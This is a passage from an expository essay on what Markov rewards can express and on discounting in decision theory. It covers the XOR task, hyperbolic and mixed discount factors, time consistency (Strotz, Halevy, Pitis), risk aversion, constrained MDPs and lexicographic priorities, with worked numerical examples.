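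Their simplest example of a failure involves a state that Bob can never reach. If two policies differ only in that state and Alice accepts just one of them, no reward can distinguish them, because they produce the same behaviour. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions rules out such a preference, and it is hard to see what Alice would gain from it.

In another case, there are two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. She accepts either of the two policies that do this and rejects the two that repeat an action. The task resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

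Suppose some reward made both acceptable policies optimal. If one of them never reaches the second state, its action there makes no difference, so it ties with the unacceptable policy that differs only in that state. If both reach the second state, both actions must be optimal in both states. The two policies that repeat an action are then optimal too, because any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. As Abel and colleagues note, the task is therefore impossible for every γ and every set of transition probabilities.

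A variable discount would not help Alice either. Replacing γ with Γ(s,a) still leaves the best action in one state independent of the action chosen in the other, and the argument relies only on that independence. A variable discount works for the cliff walker, whose preferences have a Markov reward but no common γ. For Alice, as for the diner who wants soup after pizza and pizza after soup, the value of one choice depends on another. She needs a reward that depends on what Bob did before, or a state that records it. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. No reward based only on the robot's position can express this, but a reward for repeating its previous move can, if the state includes that move.

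Alternatively, Alice could use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the XOR task, one reward could count how often Bob uses the first action and another how often he uses the second. If he visits both states, the acceptable policies are those for which both totals are above zero. The limit therefore comes from using a single Markov reward to express the task.

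Part of the difficulty can also come from requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except the one that always takes the second action. Any reward function that gives the three acceptable policies equal value also gives the fourth that value. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, a lower reward for the second action in both states is enough to make the fourth policy worse than the other three. The XOR task still cannot be expressed under this looser requirement.

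Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to find a suitable reward for each set or prove that none exists. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble people's goals, so the experiment shows only that the failures are not limited to a few contrived cases. An environment with a single state has no such failures, because one can reward each acceptable action equally, so Abel and Ho overstate the theorem when they informally describe it as showing that every finite environment contains one.

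Bowling and colleagues raise a more basic objection to defining a goal as a set of policies, because the agent then only has to carry one out, with nothing left to work out. They prefer to define goals over histories, where the XOR preference would violate their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. But a designer may well know which behaviour is acceptable before knowing why, and the impossibility proof applies to that designer.

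Even when each of several environments has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this while treating the discount factor γ as part of the environment. They conclude that a designer has to know which environment the agent will act in before choosing its reward.

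## Hyperbolic discounting and combinations of different discount factors

The agent on the cliff discounts differently after different actions. Hyperbolic discounting, the best-known alternative to a fixed γ, treats all actions alike but lets the discount per step depend on the delay. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+κt), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step halves the value of a reward, while the tenth reduces the remaining value by only an eleventh.

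Economists and psychologists use this curve to explain why people change their minds. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a standard example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. If satisfaction is proportional to money, no fixed daily γ produces this reversal, because the $110 is worth more on both occasions when γ is above 0.909 and the $100 is worth more on both when γ is lower. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.2 per day make the $110 worth 15.3 and the $100 worth 14.3 at the start, but 91.7 and 100 when the earlier payment is due. The preference switches five days before that payment.

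Hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … when κ = 1), unlike the weights from a fixed γ below 1. A steady reward therefore has infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter mention a substitute that raises 1+κt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite.

### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

It is tempting to conclude that anyone who departs from a constant rate will break their own plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this requires a further assumption. He considers single payments and gives a person a separate ranking of them for each evaluation date, the date on which the person compares them. Three properties are possible:

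- Stationarity. Delaying both payments by the same time, with the evaluation date fixed, does not change the preference between them.
- Time invariance. Moving both payments and the evaluation date by the same time does not change the preference. The person applies the same rule afresh at each date.
- Dynamic consistency, which Halevy calls time consistency. Moving only the evaluation date does not change the preference.

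Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, because each concerns a shift in dates that can be made by combining the other two shifts. For example, moving only the evaluation date forward by a month is the same as moving both the evaluation date and the payments forward by a month, then moving the payments back. Preferences between the payments stay the same in the first step if time invariance holds and in the second if stationarity holds, so together the two properties imply time consistency. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) extends this result from single payments to whole streams.

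A hyperbolic discounter who always counts delays from today satisfies time invariance but not stationarity, so her plans will sometimes change. A person whose fixed γ drops from 0.95 to 0.8 when he loses his job has stationary preferences before and after, yet he may abandon his earlier plans. A person can also discount at a non-constant rate and stay consistent, provided her rule changes with the date. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a preference for wine that violates stationarity, even though the person never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. He finds some intuitive appeal in dynamic consistency but none in stationarity.

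### Plans that a later self will not follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider will carry out an earlier plan. He distinguished weighting a future pleasure by its calendar date from weighting it by its nearness. A man may care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because the day is near. Only the second weight changes as time passes. In the discrete form of Strotz's model, the value of a plan at date τ is the sum over dates t of λ(t−τ) · u(C(t), t), where C(t) is consumption at date t. The weight λ depends only on the distance from τ, while the utility u may also depend on the calendar date.

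The best way to spend a fixed stock makes the weight λ times marginal satisfaction equal at every date. Suppose a woman has 110 units of food for three days, her weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the marginal satisfaction from C units is 1/C. She plans to eat in proportion to the weights, which means 60, 30 and 20 units. The next morning she has 50 units left and gives the two remaining days weights of 1 and 1/2, so she now wants to eat 33.3 and 16.7 instead of 30 and 20, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz calls a person who does not recognise that her plans change in this way a spendthrift. If her weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/4, she would want to divide the last two days' food in the ratio 2 to 1 on both mornings.

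Strotz proves that a plan generally remains optimal when reconsidered later only if the discount weight λ falls by the same proportion in each unit of time. He calls this the harmony case. The utility u can still depend on the calendar date, so a person can count a birthday double without later wanting to change the plan.

Someone who foresees the conflict can precommit, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, or can choose only among plans they will later follow. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the second strategy by treating the agent's later selves as players in a game. At step 1, their agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. It can take 4 at once, which is worth 8, or take 1 and continue. Continuing would be worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if the agent then took 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. But at step 2 it will give weights of 3 and 1 to the remaining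 steps, and will prefer an immediate 3. Continuing is therefore worth only 2 + 3 = 5 by the original weights, so the agent should take the 4 at once.

### Weights that stay in proportion

Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k,t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is dynamically consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

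d(k,t) = αₖ · d(1,t) for every t ≥ k.

The later weights may all be larger or smaller than the original ones, but the ratios between them must stay the same. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking. It is also necessary. If a later set of weights had a different ratio between two dates, an agent could face a choice between two rewards, one at each date, that were equally good by the original weights. A small change in one reward would then produce a choice on which the two sets of weights disagreed.

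If weights depend only on the delay, this condition allows only a fixed γ. The weight at step 2 on a reward at step t+1 equals d(1,t), because the delay is the same, and by the condition it also equals α₂ · d(1,t+1). Each weight used at step 1 is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before, so γ = 1/α₂.

Without that restriction, almost any list of weights gives consistent choices, as long as the agent keeps to it. For example, an agent that gives full weight to every reward up to a fixed date and none afterwards is consistent, but one that always looks two steps ahead is not, and it can do very badly. Suppose it can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. Waiting one more step always brings more, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4, which is worth about 0.61 at the start.

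If the two-step agent can predict its own choices, it may collect at step 1 because it expects to wait at step 2, or wait at step 1 because it expects to collect at step 2. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no later self has a reason to deviate if the others keep to the pattern. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights. They also prove a limit on the agent's loss, as judged by its original weights, that depends on how much its weights differ between dates. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a fixed γ, therefore do little harm.

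### A mixture of 0.9 and 0.5

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two discounted sums of the same rewards, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. A reward t steps away then has weight

D(t) = ½ · 0.9ᵗ + ½ · 0.5ᵗ.

The one-step ratio D(t+1)/D(t) rises with the delay, because the part with γ = 0.5 fades faster.

| Delay t | Weight D(t) | One-step ratio | Value of 1.25 at t+1, if 1 at t counts as 1 |
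|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.946 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.806 | 1.007 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.880 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.899 | 1.124 |

The agent prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.25 one step later, but it prefers 1.25 at step 11 to 1 at step 10. These preferences violate stationarity. Whether the agent will also break its plan to wait depends on the weights it uses when it reaches step 10.

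If the agent starts afresh with equal weights, the ratio is 0.70 again and it takes the reward of 1, contrary to its plan. If it keeps the original weights, the ratio is still D(11)/D(10), about 0.90, and it waits for the reward of 1.25. By then the two parts have shrunk to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so the agent acts almost as if its discount factor were 0.9. To stay consistent, it has to know that ten steps have passed, which an ordinary state may not record. A modeller can add either a clock or the current proportion between the two parts to the state.

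### People and objectives with unequal discount factors

The two discount factors may belong to two people, or to two aims of the same person. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses the example of someone who chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, and work has a reward of 0.3 and γ = 0.9. The person adds the two discounted sums:

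| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the person makes the same calculation tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play that day and work from the next. A person who recalculates every day therefore plays for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

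Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. Each objective satisfies the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and so must the combined preference. He adds Pareto indifference: if every objective ranks two prospects as equally good, so does the combination. A theorem of Harsanyi then makes the combined utility a weighted sum of the separate utilities, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ everywhere. Now compare two continuations after some action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in their value for the two objectives. Before the action, each difference shrinks by its own discount factor. If the combination has a discount factor γ of its own, this requires

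w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ · (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

Since Δ₁ and Δ₂ can vary independently and neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. The same holds if the discounts vary with state and action, because the argument applies to each state and action separately.

A consistent combination is possible if the weights can depend on the past. This means multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step, as the agent with the original mixture does. After one step, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Another day of play then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a day of work adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person keeps to the plan. The combined reward is no longer Markov in the original state, even though both separate rewards are. But the agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history. These numbers don't determine the combination's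 own discount factor, because multiplying all the weights by a common factor changes no choice. Pitis treats the value of this discount factor as an unanswered normative question.

Economists have proved similar results about groups that share a stream of consumption, such as a family with joint savings. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv prove that if the members' discount factors differ, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent. They also show that non-dictatorial voting produces intransitive decisions. Millner and Heal, who cite earlier observations by Stephen Marglin, Martin Feldstein and Stéphane Zuber, dispute that the inconsistency is unavoidable, because they say the result includes time invariance in its definition of consistency.

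A weighted sum of the members' discounted utilities is dynamically consistent exactly when each member's weight at date τ is proportional to wᵢγᵢ^τ, where wᵢ is the member's initial weight and γᵢ the member's discount factor. The sum is time-invariant exactly when the weights never change. If the discount factors differ, the group cannot have both properties, even though each member does. The members' own preferences therefore cannot determine which property the group should keep.

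Shrinking weights may seem unfair to the impatient members. In the mixture of 0.9 and 0.5, the impatient member has less than 0.3 per cent of the total weight after ten steps. Millner and Heal reply that the same preferences result from constant weights on lifetime utility, counted from the beginning and including the past, so the impatient member has had their share early. This defence suits partners who made an agreement at the start. It is weaker for successive generations, who did not, and Millner and Heal consider time invariance more plausible as a description of decisions between such groups.

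Pitis also doubts that the first decision-maker should control the distant future. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the weights at each step blend those carried over from the past, with share η, and new ones. At η = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step. In one calculation, the person's tastes shift over the first ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.9, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the new pattern. Judged by the person's preferences at the first step, this has a value of 3.105, compared with 3.200 for η = 1 and 2.635 for η = 0. Setting η = 0.9 therefore keeps most of the benefit of consistency, although the first decision-maker eventually loses control.

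### An unknown chance of ending

The mixture can also describe an agent that has no impatience but does not know how likely the process is to continue. Suppose the continuation probability is equally likely to be 0.9 at every step or 0.5 at every step. The probability that a reward t steps away will arrive is then D(t). If the process is still running after ten steps, the probability of the safer case rises from 50 to 99.7 per cent by Bayes' rule. The updated probabilities are in the same proportion as the two terms of D(10), so the agent keeps to its plan. If it went back to equal weights, it would be ignoring the evidence that the process has survived.

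Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the hazard rate can produce hyperbolic discounting. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, the probability of surviving until time t is 1/(1+κt). In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues applied a related identity to reinforcement learning. The average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t), so a program can learn values for many fixed discount factors at once and combine them to approximate hyperbolically discounted values.

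Survival for a time τ lowers the expected hazard from κ to κ/(1+κτ). In the example with $100 and $110, the expected hazard falls from 0.2 to about 0.029 after thirty days without a mishap. The $110 is then worth about $107 in immediate money, so the person waits for it. An unknown hazard can explain why somebody gives different answers today about near and distant payments, but not why they reverse their choice later, unless they fail to update their estimate of the hazard.

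### Evidence from people

In many experiments, participants answer all the questions on one date. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, people judged $15 now to be as good as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. The implied yearly discount rates fall from 277 to 139 to 63 per cent. These answers conflict with a constant rate applied to money, but they cannot show whether anyone would later change a plan.

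Halevy therefore questioned the same people twice, four weeks apart. His subjects, first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. For each list of choices, he recorded the amount at which the student switched to waiting. In the first session, the $100 was available immediately in the first list and after four weeks in the second. In the second session, a third list repeated the choices from the second, with the $100 now available immediately. Equal switching amounts in the first and second lists indicate stationarity, in the first and third time invariance, and in the second and third dynamic consistency.

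In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's early or late choice would count, so students might have repeated their earlier answers to reduce their risk. In a second experiment, with a five-week gap, only the late choices counted, and students did not know in advance what the second session would involve. Students received real payments in both experiments, but only a few in each class were paid from the $100 lists. The others were paid from similar lists based on $10.

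| Properties that the $100 choices satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of students made dynamically consistent choices, as did 42 per cent in the second. If differences of up to $1 count as equality, the figures are 60 and 56 per cent. Under the usual hyperbolic account, a student applies the same rule at both dates and demands more for an immediate delay than for a distant one. Only 3 students in the main experiment and 5 in the second fit that description. Many more, 25 and 12 respectively, had stationary preferences but changed their choices later, so an experiment on a single date would have missed their inconsistency.

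Halevy suggests reasons for these changes that have little to do with hyperbolic discounting. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who chose an immediate $100 over even a delayed $110 in at least one list, only 4 made time-invariant choices, perhaps because the others were short of cash on one of the dates. Some of the students who were consistent but did not discount at a constant rate may have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay. These explanations fit the data, but the experiment did not test them separately.

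Choices about money delayed by a week may not measure impatience for consumption either. Halevy discusses an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, who found inconsistency in choices about effort but not about money. He attributes the difference to their design, in which participants made the first decisions about effort in a laboratory and the later ones online. In the studies he lists from outside the laboratory, a substantial minority of people gave present-biased answers, ranging from 28 per cent in one study to between 31 and 41 per cent in another.

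Combining other people's preferences produces present bias more reliably. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors always creates a present bias, as in the mixture of discount factors 0.9 and 0.5. When they asked subjects to act as social planners, three quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. According to Millner and Heal, this definition of time consistency again includes time invariance, so the 2 per cent figure does not show how many planners would have broken a plan.

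A recent model drops the assumption that the weight of a reward depends only on its date. Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, proposes that people pay more attention to larger rewards and have a limited amount of attention to divide. The weight of a reward s_t in period t is

w_t = d_t · exp(u(s_t)/λ) / Σⱼ dⱼ · exp(u(sⱼ)/λ),

where d_t is an ordinary discount weight, λ now stands for the cost of shifting attention, and the sum covers every period in the sequence. If all the dⱼ are 1, a single reward with utility u after T periods has weight 1/(1 + T · exp(−u/λ)). This is a hyperbola whose κ is smaller for larger rewards. Halevy's students showed a similar effect, since on average they asked for about 6 per cent extra to delay $10 by a week, but less than 4 per cent to delay $100.

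Under hyperbolic discounting, delaying two rewards equally can only make people more willing to wait for the later one. Wang's model can also produce the opposite. Let d_t = 0.9ᵗ and λ = 1, and compare a reward with utility 10 after one period with a reward of 11 after 21 periods. They are worth about 10 and 11, so the person waits. If both come 60 periods later, they are worth about 7.8 and 5.9, so the person chooses the earlier one. Wang cites a 2021 eye-tracking experiment in which attention influenced choices between earlier and later rewards, and several correlational studies, three of them from 2025 and 2026. Most of this work involves single rewards, but the model's main claim is about how the rewards in a sequence compete for attention.

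## Attitudes to risk and to when uncertainty is resolved

Someone who discounts hyperbolically and someone who uses a fixed γ disagree about delay, but they treat risk in the same way. Suppose a fair coin determines a person's rewards in two successive periods. Lottery A pays (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Lottery B pays (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. With a fixed γ the values are

A: ½(1 + γ) + ½(0 + 0) = ½(1 + γ)

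B: ½(1 + 0) + ½(0 + γ) = ½(1 + γ).

The two lotteries have the same expected discounted sum for every γ, because both pay 1 with probability one half in each period, and an expected discounted sum depends only on the probabilities within each period. Hyperbolic weights of 1 and 1/2 also give both lotteries the same value, 0.75.

But if the periods are two harvests, A brings either two good years or two failures, while B guarantees exactly one good year. A farmer could reasonably prefer B. A curved satisfaction function does not capture this preference, because A and B have the same odds of 1 and 0 in each period, and so the same expected satisfaction whatever values one assigns to these outcomes.

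### Risk neutrality about discounted sums

In 2013 Matthew Sobel argued that the axioms behind discounting imply risk neutrality. He assumed that a person's preferences over random streams of rewards satisfy four axioms: the person can rank all streams consistently (weak ordering), the ranking is continuous, the person is not indifferent between all streams (nontriviality), and the ranking satisfies a less familiar condition called decomposition. Under these axioms, the person compares streams by their present values, with unique discount factors. If a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also represents the preferences, it must be a straight line.

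Decomposition is the key axiom. Together with its converse, it means that a person prefers X to Y exactly when they prefer the difference X − Y to nothing. Let D be a fair bet that wins or loses 1, and −D the same bet with the signs reversed. The difference between nothing and −D is D, so a person who prefers D to nothing must also prefer nothing to −D. But D and −D have the same odds, so an expected-utility maximiser values them equally and cannot prefer D to nothing. By the same reasoning, they cannot prefer nothing to D.

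Sobel (2024) later qualified the result by separating decomposition from its converse. Without the converse, the four axioms give a linear function followed by a second function that never decreases, and preferences can be consistent with discounting without being risk neutral. If the person ranks random streams, the second function changes the ranking only where it is flat, because there the person treats unequal values as equal. If the person ranks only sure streams, the second function can be curved, and its expected value can then express aversion to risk.

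The person is risk-neutral about whatever quantity they add up. If that quantity is money, this is hard to accept, since a sure million is then no better than an even chance of two million or nothing. If it is satisfaction, and satisfaction is the square root of money, the person values 25 for certain as highly as an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is ordinary aversion to risk about money. They are still neutral about satisfaction, so they are indifferent between A and B if the rewards are satisfactions.

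*Once Upon a Time Preference* criticises using the curvature of one satisfaction function to describe both how much a person wants smooth consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. The usual axioms of rational choice do not require these attitudes to match, so a person can dislike uneven consumption only slightly and still dislike risk a great deal.

### Risk aversion as a variable discount

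A utility function over whole histories can express the farmer's preference for B. Let u(h) = 1 − exp(−λ · total reward in h), where λ is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. Each additional unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. If a transition t with reward r comes before the history h, the exponential of the sum splits into a product, which gives

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−λr)) + e^(−λr) · u(h).

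This has the form Bowling and colleagues derived from their axioms, with a reward of 1 − e^(−λr) and a variable discount of e^(−λr). With λ = 1, a total of 2 is worth 0.865 and a total of 1 is worth 0.632. Lottery A is therefore worth about 0.43 and lottery B about 0.63.

The same calculation works for any variable discount. Let the good outcome have reward g and discount Γ_g, and the poor outcome reward b and discount Γ_b. Then

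value of A − value of B = ½(Γ_g − Γ_b)(g − b).

An agent prefers B exactly when its discount factor is lower after a good outcome than after a poor one. With a fixed γ, the first bracket is zero, so the agent is indifferent whatever the value of γ. In Pitis's framework, the coin toss has to come first and the state has to record its result, because Γ can depend on the current state and action but not on a reward that is still uncertain.

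Under exponential utility, the discount factor reflects aversion to risk rather than impatience. The streams (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same utility, so the farmer does not mind when the good year comes. But an observer who found a discount factor of 0.37 after good years and 1 after bad ones might wrongly conclude that prosperity made the farmer impatient.

Choosing B does not seem irrational. The farmer's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and memorylessness, the condition that a common first step never changes a preference. They violate only the further assumption that every transition shrinks later differences in utility by the same factor, and the choice between A and B shows why someone might reject that assumption.

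Exponential utility with losses satisfies memorylessness but not Temporal γ-Indifference, which excludes discounts above 1, because a reward of −1 gives a discount of e, or about 2.72. In endless tasks, exponential utility can also violate Pitis's horizon continuity. For example, a person who can wait without penalty before collecting a reward of 1 gets a utility of 0.632 after any finite wait, but 0 by waiting for ever. This problem does not arise in a task of fixed length, such as the two harvests.

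### Aversion to risk combined with impatience

This aversion to risk is harder to combine with a fixed discount factor. Suppose the agent maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−S), where S is the discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.5. At each step it can take a reward of 1 for certain or an even chance of 3 or nothing.

| Step | Weight γᵗ | Utility of a sure 1 | Utility of the gamble | Better choice |
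|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.475 | sure reward |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.388 | sure reward |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.221 | 0.264 | gamble |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.156 | gamble |

The table shows the utility of each option if it were the only source of reward. The exponential makes the choices at different steps independent, so the best plan is to take the sure reward twice and gamble from then on. The agent switches even though the state and the gamble stay the same, because discounting makes later gambles smaller in present value and the agent is less averse to small gambles.

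Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the difficulty of solving such problems to this possible dependence on the date. The usual method turns the problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous state, then approximates either the states or the values. Bäuerle and Rieder trace work on exponential utility of discounted rewards to Jaquette's 1973 and 1976 papers.

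This agent violates memorylessness because adding two steps without reward before both options reverses its preference. Like the agent with a mixture of discount factors, it can keep to its plan only if it knows how many steps have passed.

The conflict is a general one. Suppose a person ranks sure streams by a discounted sum S with a fixed γ, ranks lotteries by the expected value of φ(S) for some smooth increasing function φ, and satisfies memorylessness. The slope argument from Pitis's derivation then requires

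φ(r + γS) = R(r) + Γ(r) · φ(S)

for every first reward r. Economists measure aversion to risk by a(S) = −φ″(S)/φ′(S), which does not depend on the zero or unit of utility. Both sides of the equation must show the same aversion to gambles over S, so

γ · a(r + γS) = a(S).

If r can vary continuously, the left side is independent of r only if a is constant. The equation then reduces to γa = a, so either a is 0 or γ is 1. A person who meets these conditions is either neutral about risk to the discounted sum or completely patient. Exponential utility of undiscounted rewards is the patient case.

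*Once Upon a Time Preference* reaches a similar conclusion by extending discounted expected utility to a general attitude to risk. The extension eliminates the rate of pure time preference unless one abandons certain rationality constraints, which makes it a surprising argument for patience. In the version above, someone can keep both impatience and aversion to risk by letting their attitude to a gamble depend on its date. The agent in the table does this without contradicting itself, as long as it remembers the date.

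### Goals that depend on past rewards

Exponential utility is also special because past rewards never change the attitude to the next gamble. Most other utility functions lack this property. Suppose a tenant needs a total reward of 1 to pay the rent and has no use for more. The tenant wants another chance after a first reward of 0 but is indifferent to one after a first reward of 1. These preferences violate memorylessness but satisfy every expected-utility axiom, and it would be absurd to call them irrational. To model them, the state has to include the running total. Bäuerle and Rieder describe an earlier model in which utility depends on the complete history, which its author compressed into a "summary space". They use a similar idea.

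A penalty on variance also requires memory, but it is easier to criticise. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely, and the agent maximises the mean of its total reward minus four times the variance of that total.

| Policy for the second reward | Mean total | Variance | Score |
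|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1. An agent that does not remember the first reward cannot follow this policy, so no Markov reward on the original states can make it the only optimal policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to a violation of Temporal γ-Indifference and say that a larger state can overcome it.

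A larger state makes it possible to reward the chosen policy, but the agent still refuses a free lottery ticket that pays 1 or nothing with equal chance. The ticket has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, whereas refusing it scores 0. The agent therefore turns down a chance of gain with no possible loss. It also violates independence, because it prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0 but reverses that preference when each is mixed with an even chance of 0.

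The agent may also abandon its plan. Once it knows the first reward, no variance remains, and choosing 1 is better whether the first reward was 0 or 1. An agent that recalculates at that point gets an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, which it initially considered worse than its plan. Remembering the first reward will not prevent this unless the agent also keeps judging policies from the starting point. People may use variance as a rough measure of risk, but the lottery ticket example is a good reason not to treat it as a basic goal.

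### Limits on an average

Many practical problems have a main objective and a limit on something else, such as a plan's average cost or pollution. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some level. Bowling and colleagues use an example with two successive actions, each L or R.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
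|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The average second reward must not be negative. Let P be an even chance of RL or RR. P has an average main reward of 0.5 and meets the constraint because its average second reward is 0. LL has a main reward of 1 but violates the constraint, so the agent prefers P to LL.

If each option is mixed with an even chance of RR, the mixture with P has averages of 0.25 and 0.5, and the mixture with LL has averages of 0.5 and 0. Both now meet the limit, and the mixture with LL has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, which requires the preference to stay the same when both options are mixed with RR in the same proportion.

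Continuity fails too. An even chance of LR or RR meets the limit with a main reward of 0, so it ranks between P and LL. P alone is better than this middle option, but mixing P with any chance of LL breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse. No probability of LL therefore makes the mixture and the middle option equally good. In the printed version, Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option, but RR meets the limit. The argument works with LL in its place.

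Maximising the main reward plus μ times the second reward does not solve the problem. LL and RL are then worth 1 − μ, and RR is worth μ. If μ is below one half, the agent picks LL or RL and breaks the limit. If μ is above one half, it picks RR and gets no main reward. At one half, all three are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the even mixture that the constrained problem requires. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that constrained problems cannot in general be converted into ordinary MDPs this way.

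Violating independence leads the agent to break its own plans. Suppose a coin gives the agent RR on heads and a choice between P and LL on tails. Before the toss, the agent plans to choose LL, since RR on heads would offset LL's cost. After tails, only P meets the limit, so an agent that applies the limit again will choose P. This inconsistency counts against treating the limit as part of what the agent ultimately wants. It is a weaker objection to an outside rule, such as a yearly cap on a company's expected emissions, which the company can obey by sticking to its original calculation.

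### Strict priorities

A person who instead insists that one aim always comes first gives up continuity but can keep independence. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a utility can still represent such preferences, but it may have to be a list of numbers. Two lists are compared lexicographically, by the first number that differs between them.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this theorem to sequences of events. Adding memorylessness to the remaining axioms gives

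u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is an event, τ is the sequence that follows, and r and u are now lists of numbers. Γ is a square table of numbers, or matrix, with positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. With two aims, an example is

first aim: u₁ = r₁ + 0.99u₁′

second aim: u₂ = r₂ + ku₁′ + 0.9u₂′,

where the primes mark utilities of what follows and k is any number. Later success in the first aim may affect the second, but nothing in the second aim can affect the first. If e ends the task, all the entries of Γ are zero. A stricter version of the theorem uses Temporal γ-Indifference and gives both aims the same fixed γ.

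A person with a strict priority never trades one objective for the other, so the discounts of 0.99 and 0.9 do not cause the conflict that Pitis found when he added together objectives with different discount factors.

Shakerinava and colleagues also give a simple condition, called Safety First, under which preferences need two numbers. One outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This violates continuity in the same way as the constraint did. If p and q are safe lotteries and p is better than q, adding any chance of the terrible outcome to p makes it worse than q.

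In one illustration, an agent moves through a small map for four steps, and some moves carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. From one state, the agent takes the safer route even though its reward is lower. From another, the two routes are equally safe, and the agent takes the one with more reward. The agent therefore puts safety first and uses reward only to break ties. If this preference must hold for every possible size of reward and risk, scoring each route with a single number cannot reproduce both choices.

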